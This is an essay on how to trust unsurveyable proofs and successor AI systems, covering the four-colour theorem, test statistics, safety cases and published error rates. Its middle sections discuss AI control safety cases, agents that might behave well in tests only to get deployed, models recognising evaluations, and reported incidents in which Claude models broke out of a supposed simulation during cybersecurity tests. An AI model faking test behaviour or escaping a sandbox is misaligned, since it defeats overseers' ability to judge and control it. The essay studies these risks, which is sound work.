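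This pair of configurations is unavoidable, but nobody could show that both were reducible, so mathematicians moved on to bigger clusters. To test a cluster, they listed the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it and checked that each one either extended to the countries inside or would do so after some of Kempe's swaps. A ring of six countries has 31 essentially different colourings, few enough to check by hand, but a ring of 14 has 199,291.

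In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the proof with a set of 1,834 configurations, which they later reduced to 1,482. They showed by hand that the set was unavoidable, and a computer ran for more than a month to establish that the configurations were reducible.

### What the later proofs added

Readers of the 1976 proof had to trust a long computation and a long hand argument full of diagrams. Lipton (2009), in *the four color theorem*, recalls that a number of details were wrong and had to be fixed. In 1979, Richard Lipton and two co-authors had said that people could only believe an unreadable verification blindly. He still tended to believe Appel and Haken, but not from first-hand knowledge of the proof. He knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming, and he liked Haken's insistence that earlier mathematicians had done four-fifths of the work, writing, "Someone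 like that deserves to be right." Haken's modesty is some evidence that he was careful and honest, but careful and honest people can still write programs with bugs.

Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a shorter proof in 1997. They used the same strategy with 633 configurations, wrote their own programs, and avoided some of the trickiest arguments in the original. This added a good deal of confidence, because a bug in Appel and Haken's code or a slip in their diagrams no longer threatened the theorem. Independent confirmation of this kind had settled the dispute between the topologists. But a reader still had to trust that the new programs were correct.

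In 2005 Georges Gonthier removed most of the remaining doubt. Working with Benjamin Werner, he wrote a formal version of the 1997 argument that Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq, could check. Coq checked both the mathematics and the correctness of the programs that tested the configurations. Readers no longer had to trust code written specially for this theorem. They still had to trust the hardware, the core of Coq that checks proofs, and the formal statement of the theorem, which is short enough for a person to read.

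De Millo and colleagues had predicted that for any real program, the message from an automatic verifier "will never read 'VERIFIED.'" Gonthier's result counts against the strong form of their claim, since his formal proof increased confidence even though hardly anyone reads it line by line. But the social process they described still mattered. Many people had used Coq on other proofs and had reason to report its faults, so the checker had received much of the scrutiny that would once have gone to the proof. If B wrote a new checker for its own proof, that checker would have no such history, and its verdict would deserve much less weight.

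### Does an unreadable proof make mathematics empirical?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised the best-known objection to the computer-assisted proof in 1979. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, quote his complaint that "no mathematician has seen a proof" of the theorem. Tymoczko thought that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a person can read it, check it and grasp it as a whole. Appel and Haken's argument replaced the reducibility proofs a reader would expect with an experiment, in which someone ran a program and observed the output. Tymoczko concluded that people can know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori, with the help of observation, and that accepting it as a theorem changes what "proof" means.

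Computers make mistakes. Early Pentium processors divided some numbers incorrectly, and the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered the fault when errors appeared in his calculations with primes.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people find out that they have one. Mathematicians want proofs to be surveyable so that they can check them. If a computer gives them another way to check, that changes their methods but not the concept of proof. This reply has some force, but it doesn't settle whether the new method of checking is as good as the old one.

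In the same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker questioned Tymoczko's account of traditional proofs. A mathematician who does a long calculation by hand also relies on the empirical belief that she did it correctly. If a theorem is empirical because its proof relies on a calculation having been done correctly, then much of mathematics was empirical long before 1976. Published proofs may even contain what Fallis calls universally untraversed gaps, which Frans and Kosolosky describe as steps that no member of the community has verified directly.

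Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, objects to the word "empirical" for a different reason. Extensive calculations had suggested that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof. Such calculations leave infinitely many cases unchecked. Appel and Haken's program also checked cases, but they had an argument that the list was complete. The laboratory's million recorded actions are like the Riemann calculations, while B's argument is supposed to be like the four-colour proof.

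Detlefsen and Luker's reply is the most useful one for an overseer. If every long proof depends on some reasoner having worked properly, the practical question is how likely that is in each case. Tymoczko was right that answering it requires evidence about the reasoner, whether that is B or a Pentium chip. Mathematicians have accepted several unsurveyable proofs on such evidence. One used an exhaustive search to show that a Sudoku puzzle with a unique solution needs at least 17 clues, and Tanswell and Berg doubt that anyone still thinks it is worth looking for an error in the proof.

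### Which conditions AI output meets

Trust in the four-colour theorem grew because capable people with different habits worked on the problem for decades, agreed on what counted as a gap, and had reputations to protect. An AI system's output usually meets some of these conditions much better than others.

Suppose a false proof has a 30% chance of getting past one careful reader. If five readers make unrelated mistakes, it has about a 0.24% chance of getting past all of them. If they all share the misconception that makes the proof convincing, the chance is still 30%. A laboratory can have a thousand copies of a model read B's argument overnight, but copies of one model are likely to miss the same things. A person or a model from another developer would be a more valuable reader than another copy, even if somewhat less able.

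Tanswell and Berg argue that human readers find a language model's proof harder to check than a person's, and that nobody can be sure the model has learned the same concepts as mathematicians. They conclude that its proofs can never give properly mathematical justification, however reliable the model becomes. But they also say that a person can be very well justified in believing a mathematical claim without that kind of justification, and an overseer needs no more than that. Their doubt about shared concepts is more worrying, because it also applies to B's use of "block".

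The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules to try to repair some of these conditions. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools now make it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems. Researchers used to hold back weak papers because they knew the conference's standards, but authors from outside the field may not know them. The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions. The STOC website lists 1,665 for 2027, about 17 for each of the 99 programme committee members.

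STOC's 2027 rules limit each author to five papers, require authors to put their names to public submissions, and hold human authors fully responsible for the contents. They also require a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides, but a visible human author must give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow welcomed the check on whether at least one author understands the paper, but worried that judging papers by their videos would hurt non-native English speakers. Authors will learn the decisions in February 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how well the video rule works.

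The video is a modern version of the blackboard talk with which De Millo and colleagues began. It tests whether an author understands an argument, not whether the argument is correct. Kempe could have given an excellent talk on his flawed proof in 1879. The test also works only because most people struggle to explain clearly what they don't understand. B might explain a false argument as fluently as a true one, so the laboratory would learn little from a talk by B. A talk by a staff member who had studied B's argument would be better evidence, particularly if colleagues could interrupt with questions.

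In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, sixteen mathematicians and other scholars warned that current AI techniques can produce plausible but unreliable arguments that are hard to distinguish from correct proofs. Formalisation doesn't entirely remove the problem, because someone still has to translate between human concepts and the computer's versions of them. The declaration leaves responsibility for correctness "exclusively with the human authors". It suggests that professional bodies might require human descriptions of the central arguments, formal verification when appropriate, or outside review before submission.

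Mathematicians who publish false proofs can lose their colleagues' respect, which gives them a reason to check their work. A model has no comparable career to protect, but making a person answerable for its work restores some of that incentive. This helps only if the person can find the mistakes. If a staff member signs off on B's three thousand pages without being able to check them, they will be blamed for any flaw in the monitor, but their signature won't have made a flaw less likely.

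Time may be the hardest condition to meet. Heawood did not expose Kempe's error until 1890, and 29 years passed between Appel and Haken's proof and Gonthier's. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration published by Tao (2026), 25 Fields medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems. According to the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they also complained that people announce some AI solutions too hastily to write them up properly, extract the new ideas or credit earlier work. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the declaration in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He pointed out that standards of proof have changed before, and he thought that a group of mathematicians might come to understand an AI system's work together, as already happens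 with the largest human proofs.

How much time a result needs depends on its form. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Harvard used the model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture said that a polynomial function can always be reversed if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how it stretches space, is a nonzero constant. Alpöge's function meets that condition, but it sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), so it can't be reversed. Anyone who knows some calculus can confirm this with a little algebra, whatever they think of the model. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem, told Fortune that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about why the counterexample works. Mathematicians care a great deal about the missing explanation,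 but an overseer who needed only the answer could do without it.

B's argument has no such short check, so the laboratory would have to speed up the slower parts of mathematical practice. It could ask other AI systems to prove B's main lemmas again without seeing B's proofs, to generalise them, and to derive predictions about particular actions that staff could test on both monitors. These systems might do in days what took mathematicians decades. Their results would deserve much less confidence if they had learned their mathematics from B, because they might repeat B's mistakes in every new proof.

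## The case for track record and structured argument

Many people who expect AI systems to take over AI research would treat a successor, B, much as an employer treats a new engineer. They would give B a lot of work that people can check, count its mistakes, and use that record to argue about whether B can be trusted with its intended job. Because that job usually differs from the tests, they also want B's supporters to write the argument down so that others can challenge it.

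### What a clean record shows

Suppose B completes n test tasks without a failure. Let q be the probability that it fails on any one task, and assume that the tasks are independent. B then gets through all n with probability (1 − q)^n. To find the largest q that the result leaves plausible, we can set this probability to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so

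q ≈ 3/n

If a successor AI completes n independent trials with no failures, an overseer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the bound is one in a thousand. The 95% means that if the successor's true failure rate were one in a thousand or higher, it would pass all 3,000 trials at most 5% of the time. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a thousand.

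The laboratory can infer from its million matching results that the two monitors disagree on fewer than about three in a million actions like those it recorded. But it mainly cares about dangerous actions. If the old monitor blocked only 1,000 of the million, the laboratory has tested the new one on just 1,000 actions that it should block, and the new monitor might still let through 0.3% of such actions. The other 999,000 results show only that the new monitor rarely blocks harmless actions.

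The trials may also be less independent than they look. If a few projects produced most of the recorded actions, the million actions may provide no more evidence than a few dozen independent trials. A test on past actions also lacks the guaranteed error rate of Freivalds' check.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined the most demanding case in "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (1993). Aviation authorities wanted the most critical flight software to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of operation without a failure. A thousand copies running in parallel would need more than three centuries.

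Littlewood and Strigini also looked at the problem from the side of belief. Suppose an observer starts by giving every failure rate λ equal weight. After t hours without a failure, the observer's probability density for λ is t·e^(−λt). The chance of getting through a further s hours is the average of e^(−λs) over that density:

∫ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s)

A system that has run for some length of time without failing has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. After a thousand hours without a failure, for example, it has an even chance of running for another thousand hours without one, and about one chance in a thousand of running for another million.

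An observer who starts with better information can reach a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion then depends mostly on the starting information. Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance that B has no flaw on some kind of task, and B completes 3,000 such tasks correctly. If a flawed reasoner would fail once in a hundred tasks, the laboratory can now be almost certain that B has no flaw, because a flawed B would have had less than one chance in a trillion of getting all 3,000 right. But if a flawed reasoner would fail only once in 100,000 tasks, a flawed B would have had a 97% chance of getting them all right, and the laboratory's confidence should rise from 50% to just under 51%.

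Evidence about rare flaws must therefore come from other sources, such as a simple design, a proof, or experience with the same developers' earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini considered several such sources and thought none could close a gap as large as the one in aviation. Testing can support a more modest requirement, such as Sizewell B's limit of one failure in a thousand demands, which would take about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. If the laboratory keeps the old monitor running as a backup, it can likewise accept a lower target that testing can support.

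### Safety cases

A safety case is the usual way to argue from test results that a system is safe for a particular use. Britain required safety cases from offshore oil operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must state its claims about the installation's safety, give the evidence, and explain why the evidence supports those claims.

For the monitor, the top claim might be that the new monitor will let through no more than one dangerous action in a thousand. The laboratory could support it with three smaller claims:

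1. On the test actions, the new monitor blocked everything the old one blocked.
2. The test actions resemble the ones that agents will attempt next year.
3. The old monitor's verdicts are a good guide to what is dangerous.

Suppose the laboratory is 99% sure of the first claim, 80% sure of the second and 95% sure of the third. The argument needs all three, so it can't be more than 80% likely to hold, and if no two of the claims can be false together, the probability is 74%. Rerunning the tests until the first claim is certain would add at most one percentage point. The laboratory would gain more by paying people to invent dangerous actions unlike any on record, because the second claim is the least certain.

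Writing the argument down does not ensure that anyone examines it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people, although the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found the safety case full of errors. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown for 30 years. Here a long track record made the structured argument worse, because the people writing it already believed the aircraft was safe.

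In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to advanced AI. They listed four kinds of argument a developer might make: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it would behave well even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. The first argument becomes harder to make as systems improve.

*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) works through an example of the second kind. A developer wants to show that an AI agent inside the company will not leak sensitive data. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, builds models to leak data as effectively as possible in a copy of the company's environment. The developer counts how often the models succeed and extrapolates to real use. The argument depends on whether the red team tried hard enough and whether the controls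 work at least as well in real use as in the test.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same form. The third of its eight claims about misalignment is that the company's models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across the board without anyone knowing. Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training these models received, and the results of testing them. Anthropic rates such hidden misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on any one line of evidence, but "very unlikely" based on all four together.

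Combining evidence in this way is legitimate if the four lines would fail for different reasons, but some of them may fail for the same reason. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. That would directly weaken the test results, and also the experience with earlier models to the extent that people judged those models by similar tests.

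A safety case should change when the track record changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity testing.

### Matching the people whom AI replaces

Josh Clymer, lead author of *Safety Cases*, argued in 2025 that an overseer can judge a successor against the people who would otherwise do its job, and does not have to show that it is absolutely safe. People make mistakes, leak secrets and stop paying attention to alarms. Clymer imagines an organisation that replaces its human overseers one for one with AI agents and changes nothing else. The handover improves safety if the agents are more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replace.

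Clymer expects the first half to be fairly easy to test. Staff can question the agents at length, as in a job interview, and work beside them for several months to see whose judgement turns out better. Neither test shows how the agents would manage a project that lasts for years. To test that, he suggests removing a year or two of AI research from a model's training data and asking the model to rediscover the results, which people can check because they already know them.

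Such tests would be expensive, and a laboratory could probably run only a few. If B succeeded in ten projects out of ten, its failure rate might still be as high as 26%, because a reasoner that failed that often would succeed in all ten about 5% of the time.

The second half is harder. Clymer calls agents trustworthy if their behaviour in tests is representative, in every respect that matters for safety, of their behaviour on the job. His main argument runs as follows:

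1. In tests, the agents behave more safely than people do.
2. The tests resemble the job.
3. The agents are not behaving well in tests merely to get the job and then act differently.
4. Therefore the agents will behave at least as safely on the job as they did in the tests.

The conclusion assumes that the agents' behaviour won't suddenly get worse in untested conditions. Clymer argues that good behaviour usually survives small changes in conditions, so a sudden decline would be surprising unless something intelligent caused it. An outsider might manipulate the agents or have tampered with their training data. If the laboratory has ruled out both, the only intelligent cause left is the agents themselves, which the third premise excludes.

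This argument is reasonable for misconduct but weaker for mistakes. Even without an adversary, B's reasoning about the monitor could include a false lemma about a kind of action that nobody tested. Bowkis and colleagues fear that such honest mistakes could lead to catastrophically misleading safety assessments, because many tasks in alignment research are "fuzzy", with no clear standard of success.

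Clymer recognises that tests may not resemble the job if the job would take people years. He suggests that the agents could make the tests gradually harder and correct any change in their own behaviour while it is still small. He says he doesn't know whether AI systems would return to their original behaviour in this way, but thinks the agents could investigate this as well as people could. The plan also requires the agents to go wrong in different ways. If they were all copies of one model, they could all accept the same bad idea, and none of them would notice the mistake.

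Comparing B with people doesn't require impossible certainty, but the limits of testing still apply. Nobody has measured how often a laboratory's staff approve a disastrous change to a monitor. If they do so once in a million decisions, the laboratory would need about three million trials without such an error to show that B does no worse.

Risk also depends on the amount of work. Suppose people and agents both make a serious mistake in one task in 100,000. Staff who complete 100 tasks a day will make one about every three years. Agents that complete 10,000 a day, the number Clymer uses to illustrate how people could lose track, will make one every ten days. To keep the risk the same, the agents would have to make a hundredth as many serious mistakes per task.

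Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole plan, arguing that developers can train a system to solve only problems whose solutions they can verify. If they can't tell good alignment advice from bad, training will produce advice that exploits the flaws in their judgement instead of good advice. Clymer replied that a system could learn from people to do a few months' work and then help build one that does slightly more, with each step small enough to check. He conceded that people would still have to solve what he considers the main problem, making sure that the early systems are not faking.

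### Judging the result or judging how it came about

Yudkowsky's objection is strongest if people have to judge each piece of advice on its merits. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. For example, few people would check a calculator's answer to a long multiplication by hand. They trust it because they know roughly how calculators work, and because calculators have been right about problems that people could check.

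The laboratory would judge B's output by rerunning its experiments, reading its proof and trying to get dangerous actions past the new monitor. It would judge the process by asking how training rewarded B, whether B's good work on checkable problems carries over to others, and whether its internal workings show any sign of deceit. Output checks become harder as B's work goes further beyond what people can follow, but process checks need not become harder if people understand enough about how systems like B generalise.

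A laboratory can check B's process by planting errors. Suppose it gives B 60 monitors with known holes, mixed in with sound ones, and B finds 57 of the holes and raises no false alarms. B then reports that the new monitor has no hole. If the laboratory had put the chance of a hole at 10%, and B misses 5% of holes, it should now put the chance at about 0.6%. Clymer proposes a similar check for the logs of AI researchers, in which people would insert sabotage, train models to find it, and see whether the models also find sabotage that nobody inserted.

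Staff can plant only the kinds of hole they can think of, so B may find all of those and still miss a kind that nobody has thought of. The calculation also assumes that B reports honestly in both cases, although it has more to gain from concealing a hole in its own monitor than one in somebody else's.

Some alignment research produces results that people can score. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as violating people's privacy. Claude worked on one kind at a time, searching the literature and proposing methods and data. It improved the benchmark results for all ten without making the models less capable. But a model can score better on a privacy benchmark without respecting privacy, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment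 research "enormously challenging".

### What METR measured in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how much work an AI model can do by itself. The measure, called a time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

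This measures ability rather than reliability. A model that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks has about one chance in a thousand of completing ten in a row. An overseer could stop checking only at a much higher success rate, and the tasks a model completes at that rate are presumably much shorter.

The exact figures are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the task times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

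Equal steps on the scale are not equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty. Although both are tenfold increases, going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

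METR also tried tasks that nobody can score automatically, which matter more for choosing and judging successors. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Still, METR called newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. So people have the least evidence about how well models decide what to test, which is the skill an AI overseer would need most.

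OpenAI found similar unevenness in work from its own researchers. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. An overseer who had watched only the training-run checks would have greatly overestimated how well the agents would do at the coding tasks. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, but people still judged which results to pursue.

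Outside evaluators often see only part of what they need. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five test tasks. It did not try to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic later gave METR much deeper access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

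The conclusions can also go out of date quickly. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as "far from substituting" for the company's researchers. Anthropic's measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Six weeks later, METR published its estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because AI could account for most of a doubling without doubling the pace by itself. But an overseer who took the first finding to show a comfortable margin would have had to reconsider within two months.

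### Using existing models to assess new ones

Developers already use AI systems for much of the checking, because people could not read all the transcripts. In Petri, an auditing tool Anthropic released in 2025, one model plays the users and tools that the tested model interacts with, and another scores the interaction. Anthropic's main alignment test for new models is a similar automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the new model achieved the best results of any model so far, but notes that the company's alignment testing still has limits.

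A model's best overall score can hide a decline in some areas. According to the system card, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. A good record on surveillance for Opus 5 would therefore have been a poor guide to how Opus 5.5 behaved. In tests without Anthropic's usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious user requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

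A search Anthropic ran in 2026 shows both what model-run checking can do and how it can go wrong. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after being told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first used an AI agent to search for transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, then scanned about 141,000 of them and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed them all. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

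No human team could have read 9.2 million transcripts in the time. But finding four known incidents is a small test of the reviewer. A search that missed half of such incidents would still have found all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the wider search. It could have learned more by hiding a few hundred realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many Claude reported.

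The August *Risk Report* also has a section for Claude's review of the argument that the risk is low. A capable model may well find gaps that its developers missed, and asking it takes little effort. But Claude is closely related to the models whose safety is in question and may share their blind spots.

Human reviewers also had limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence described, but could not independently confirm that evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

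Developers could measure how reliable a model's reviews are by testing the reviewer as they would test B. They could take several safety cases, remove a necessary premise from some, change an experimental result in others, and ask the model to assess them all without telling it which ones they had altered. If it approved a third of the altered cases, its approval of the real one would be weak evidence, however intelligent its comments were.

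## How often published proofs are wrong

An overseer who refuses to rely on a successor AI because its reasoning might contain a mistake is applying a standard that mathematicians may not meet. Mathematical proof is about the most careful informal reasoning people do, so its error rate gives some idea of how much certainty an overseer can reasonably demand from a successor that does not supply a formal proof. Nobody knows that rate precisely. Estimates range from under 1% of papers to about half, largely because people counted different things.

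### Slips, repairable gaps and false theorems

A slip is a wrong or incomplete statement that a competent reader can correct without a new idea. According to *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Google DeepMind's model Gemini 4 found one while rewriting a paper on Bayesian learning in the proof assistant Lean. Several of the paper's theorems omitted the condition that a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits its data, has a smallest value. Some functions have none, such as e^(−x), which gets ever closer to 0 as x grows but never reaches it. Gemini added the condition and proved the corrected theorems.

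A published proof has a repairable gap when its argument fails but another argument reaches the same conclusion, or one close enough for every use. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, described such a gap in his own work in a 2014 essay, "The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations". In the early 1990s he wrote a paper on motivic cohomology, a theory that links algebraic equations to the study of shapes. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and built on it. Voevodsky did not discover that the proof of a key lemma was wrong until 1999–2000, when he lectured on the subject while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. He could not prove the lemma as stated, but he proved a weaker and more complicated one that was enough for all the applications. In *Proof errors*, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein quotes Voevodsky's conclusion that a technical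 argument by a trusted author that resembles arguments known to be correct "is hardly ever checked in detail."

If a theorem is false, no new argument can prove it. In 1970 the mathematician Noel Baker relied on a claim about entire functions, which are functions that a single power series defines at every complex number. His argument concerned any entire function that is not a polynomial and any two separate regions without holes. It implied that, for at least one of the regions, the set of all points that the function sends into that region is disconnected.

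The exponential function e^z fits the claim. The points it sends to within 1 of 0 form a single half-plane, but the points it sends to within 1 of 5 form infinitely many separate pieces, because e^z repeats every 2πi. Julien Duval eventually noticed a flaw in Baker's argument, and in 2018 Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith showed that the claim is false. For the function e^z + z, there are infinitely many separate regions such that the points sent into each region form a single piece. Other mathematicians had used Baker's argument, so Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith also listed the papers affected.

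False theorems can do practical harm. *The error rate of algorithm analyses* (Bernstein, 2025) describes XCB, a method of encrypting disks. A refereed 2007 paper claimed to prove that breaking XCB would be about as hard as breaking AES, the standard cipher inside it, and XCB became a standard in 2010. A later refereed paper found a flaw in the proof and an attack on disks with unusual block lengths, but gave a new security theorem for normal lengths. In 2024 two teams independently broke XCB at normal lengths too. The original proof and its repair shared a fatal flaw that both papers' authors and referees had missed.

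### What people have counted

The best-known estimate is that a third of published mathematics papers contain an error. It comes from reviews that George Bergman, a ring theorist at Berkeley, wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*, which describes newly published papers. Bergman was one of the few reviewers who read the papers carefully. Leslie Lamport went through the 51 reviews Bergman had written by the early 1990s and found errors in 17 of the papers. He counted only false statements, in a proof or a result, that the author had believed, and left out mistakes that were easy to correct.

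In later talks Lamport said that about a third of refereed papers contain incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), he apologised for this and changed the wording to incorrect proofs or theorems. The correction matters because Bergman had reported a false result in only eight of the 17 papers. *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022) gives figures for all 84 of Bergman's reviews. Bergman found serious errors in 28 of the papers (a third), including 11 (13% of all the papers) with false results. Two of the first eight false results were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had also found errors.

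Lamport warns that this evidence is meagre. The papers were not a random sample, and all came from one reviewer's speciality. Lamport also had to judge which mistakes were serious. When he repeated the count about 25 years later, he couldn't decide how to class one paper and counted it as correct to match his earlier total. He knows of no reason to expect other fields to differ much, but Bernstein suggests that some could, because where proofs combine many earlier results, each proof is exposed to more of other people's mistakes. The count could also be too low, since Bergman may have missed some errors.

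Philip Davis wrote in 1972 that a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* had told him, "somewhat in jest", that 50% of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. Greiffenhagen notes in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024) that people often quote this figure and that it may be an exaggeration. A reader's comment on Shape of Code's *What is the error rate for published mathematical proofs?* traces another version to a 1983 book by Gila Hanna. In that version, about half of the proofs were incomplete or contained errors, but the theorems were essentially true. Richard Hamming attributed a similar remark to Ralph Boas, who had edited *Mathematical Reviews*. All three versions may go back to one conversation. None has a sample or a definition of "flawed", so together they are only an experienced editor's impression.

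The lowest figure comes from Joseph Grcar's 2013 article "Errors and Corrections in Mathematics Literature". Grcar found that published corrections affected well below 1% of papers in almost every field of mathematics. But a wrong paper enters that count only if someone finds the mistake and the journal prints a notice, so the figure is only a lower limit on the rate of error. Grcar thought that mathematicians make mistakes about as often as other researchers and that a culture of perfection discourages them from discussing it. Bernstein doubts that mathematicians make mistakes as often, because logic alone can in principle settle whether a complete proof is correct, but not whether an experiment is.

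Greiffenhagen's research helps explain how so many errors could get past referees. He interviewed 95 people, nearly all of them editors of mathematics journals. They told him that a paper often has only one referee, who seldom reads it line by line. Referees look closely at the places where they expect difficulty and at anything suspicious, and they take the author's reputation into account. They rarely find an outright mistake. More often they find a step they can't follow and ask the author to explain it. The author usually can, but sometimes withdraws the paper. The editors expected a referee to make sure a paper was likely to be correct, and held the author responsible for any remaining errors.

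### What AI systems have counted

AI systems can check far more papers than Bergman could, but their findings also need checking. In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) used a system built with GPT-5 and Claude to analyse over 37,000 papers, according to the abstract. The system reported errors in 9.6% of papers on numerical analysis and 11.4% of those on dynamical systems. The paper's figures are inconsistent. Those two fields alone account for more than 44,000 papers, and the conclusion gives the total as over 65,000. Category theory has an error rate of 6.1% in the table and 0% in the discussion.

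Rivin's system compared each paper's reasoning with its own and gave verdicts such as "paper wrong, model correct". Rivin chose mathematics because he could judge the output as a mathematician, and he cites the fact that the system found errors in his own papers as a sign that it is objective. But he does not report having experts check a random sample of the verdicts, so nobody knows how often the system wrongly flagged a sound paper. If it did so one time in ten, it would report a 10% error rate in a literature with no errors.

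The paper's own examples give some cause for concern. The system found errors in seven works by Leonhard Euler, but in four of these the verdict was "both wrong", meaning the system's mathematics was also wrong. In one of the four, it stated that the gaps between the exponents in the series 1 + x + x³ + x⁴ + x⁶ + x⁷ + … are unbounded, when they actually alternate between 1 and 2.

The measured error rate depends as much on what counts as an error as on how accurate the checker is. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to examine 2,500 published papers on AI and flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. Between 24% and 36% had a potentially substantive mistake, depending on where they had appeared.

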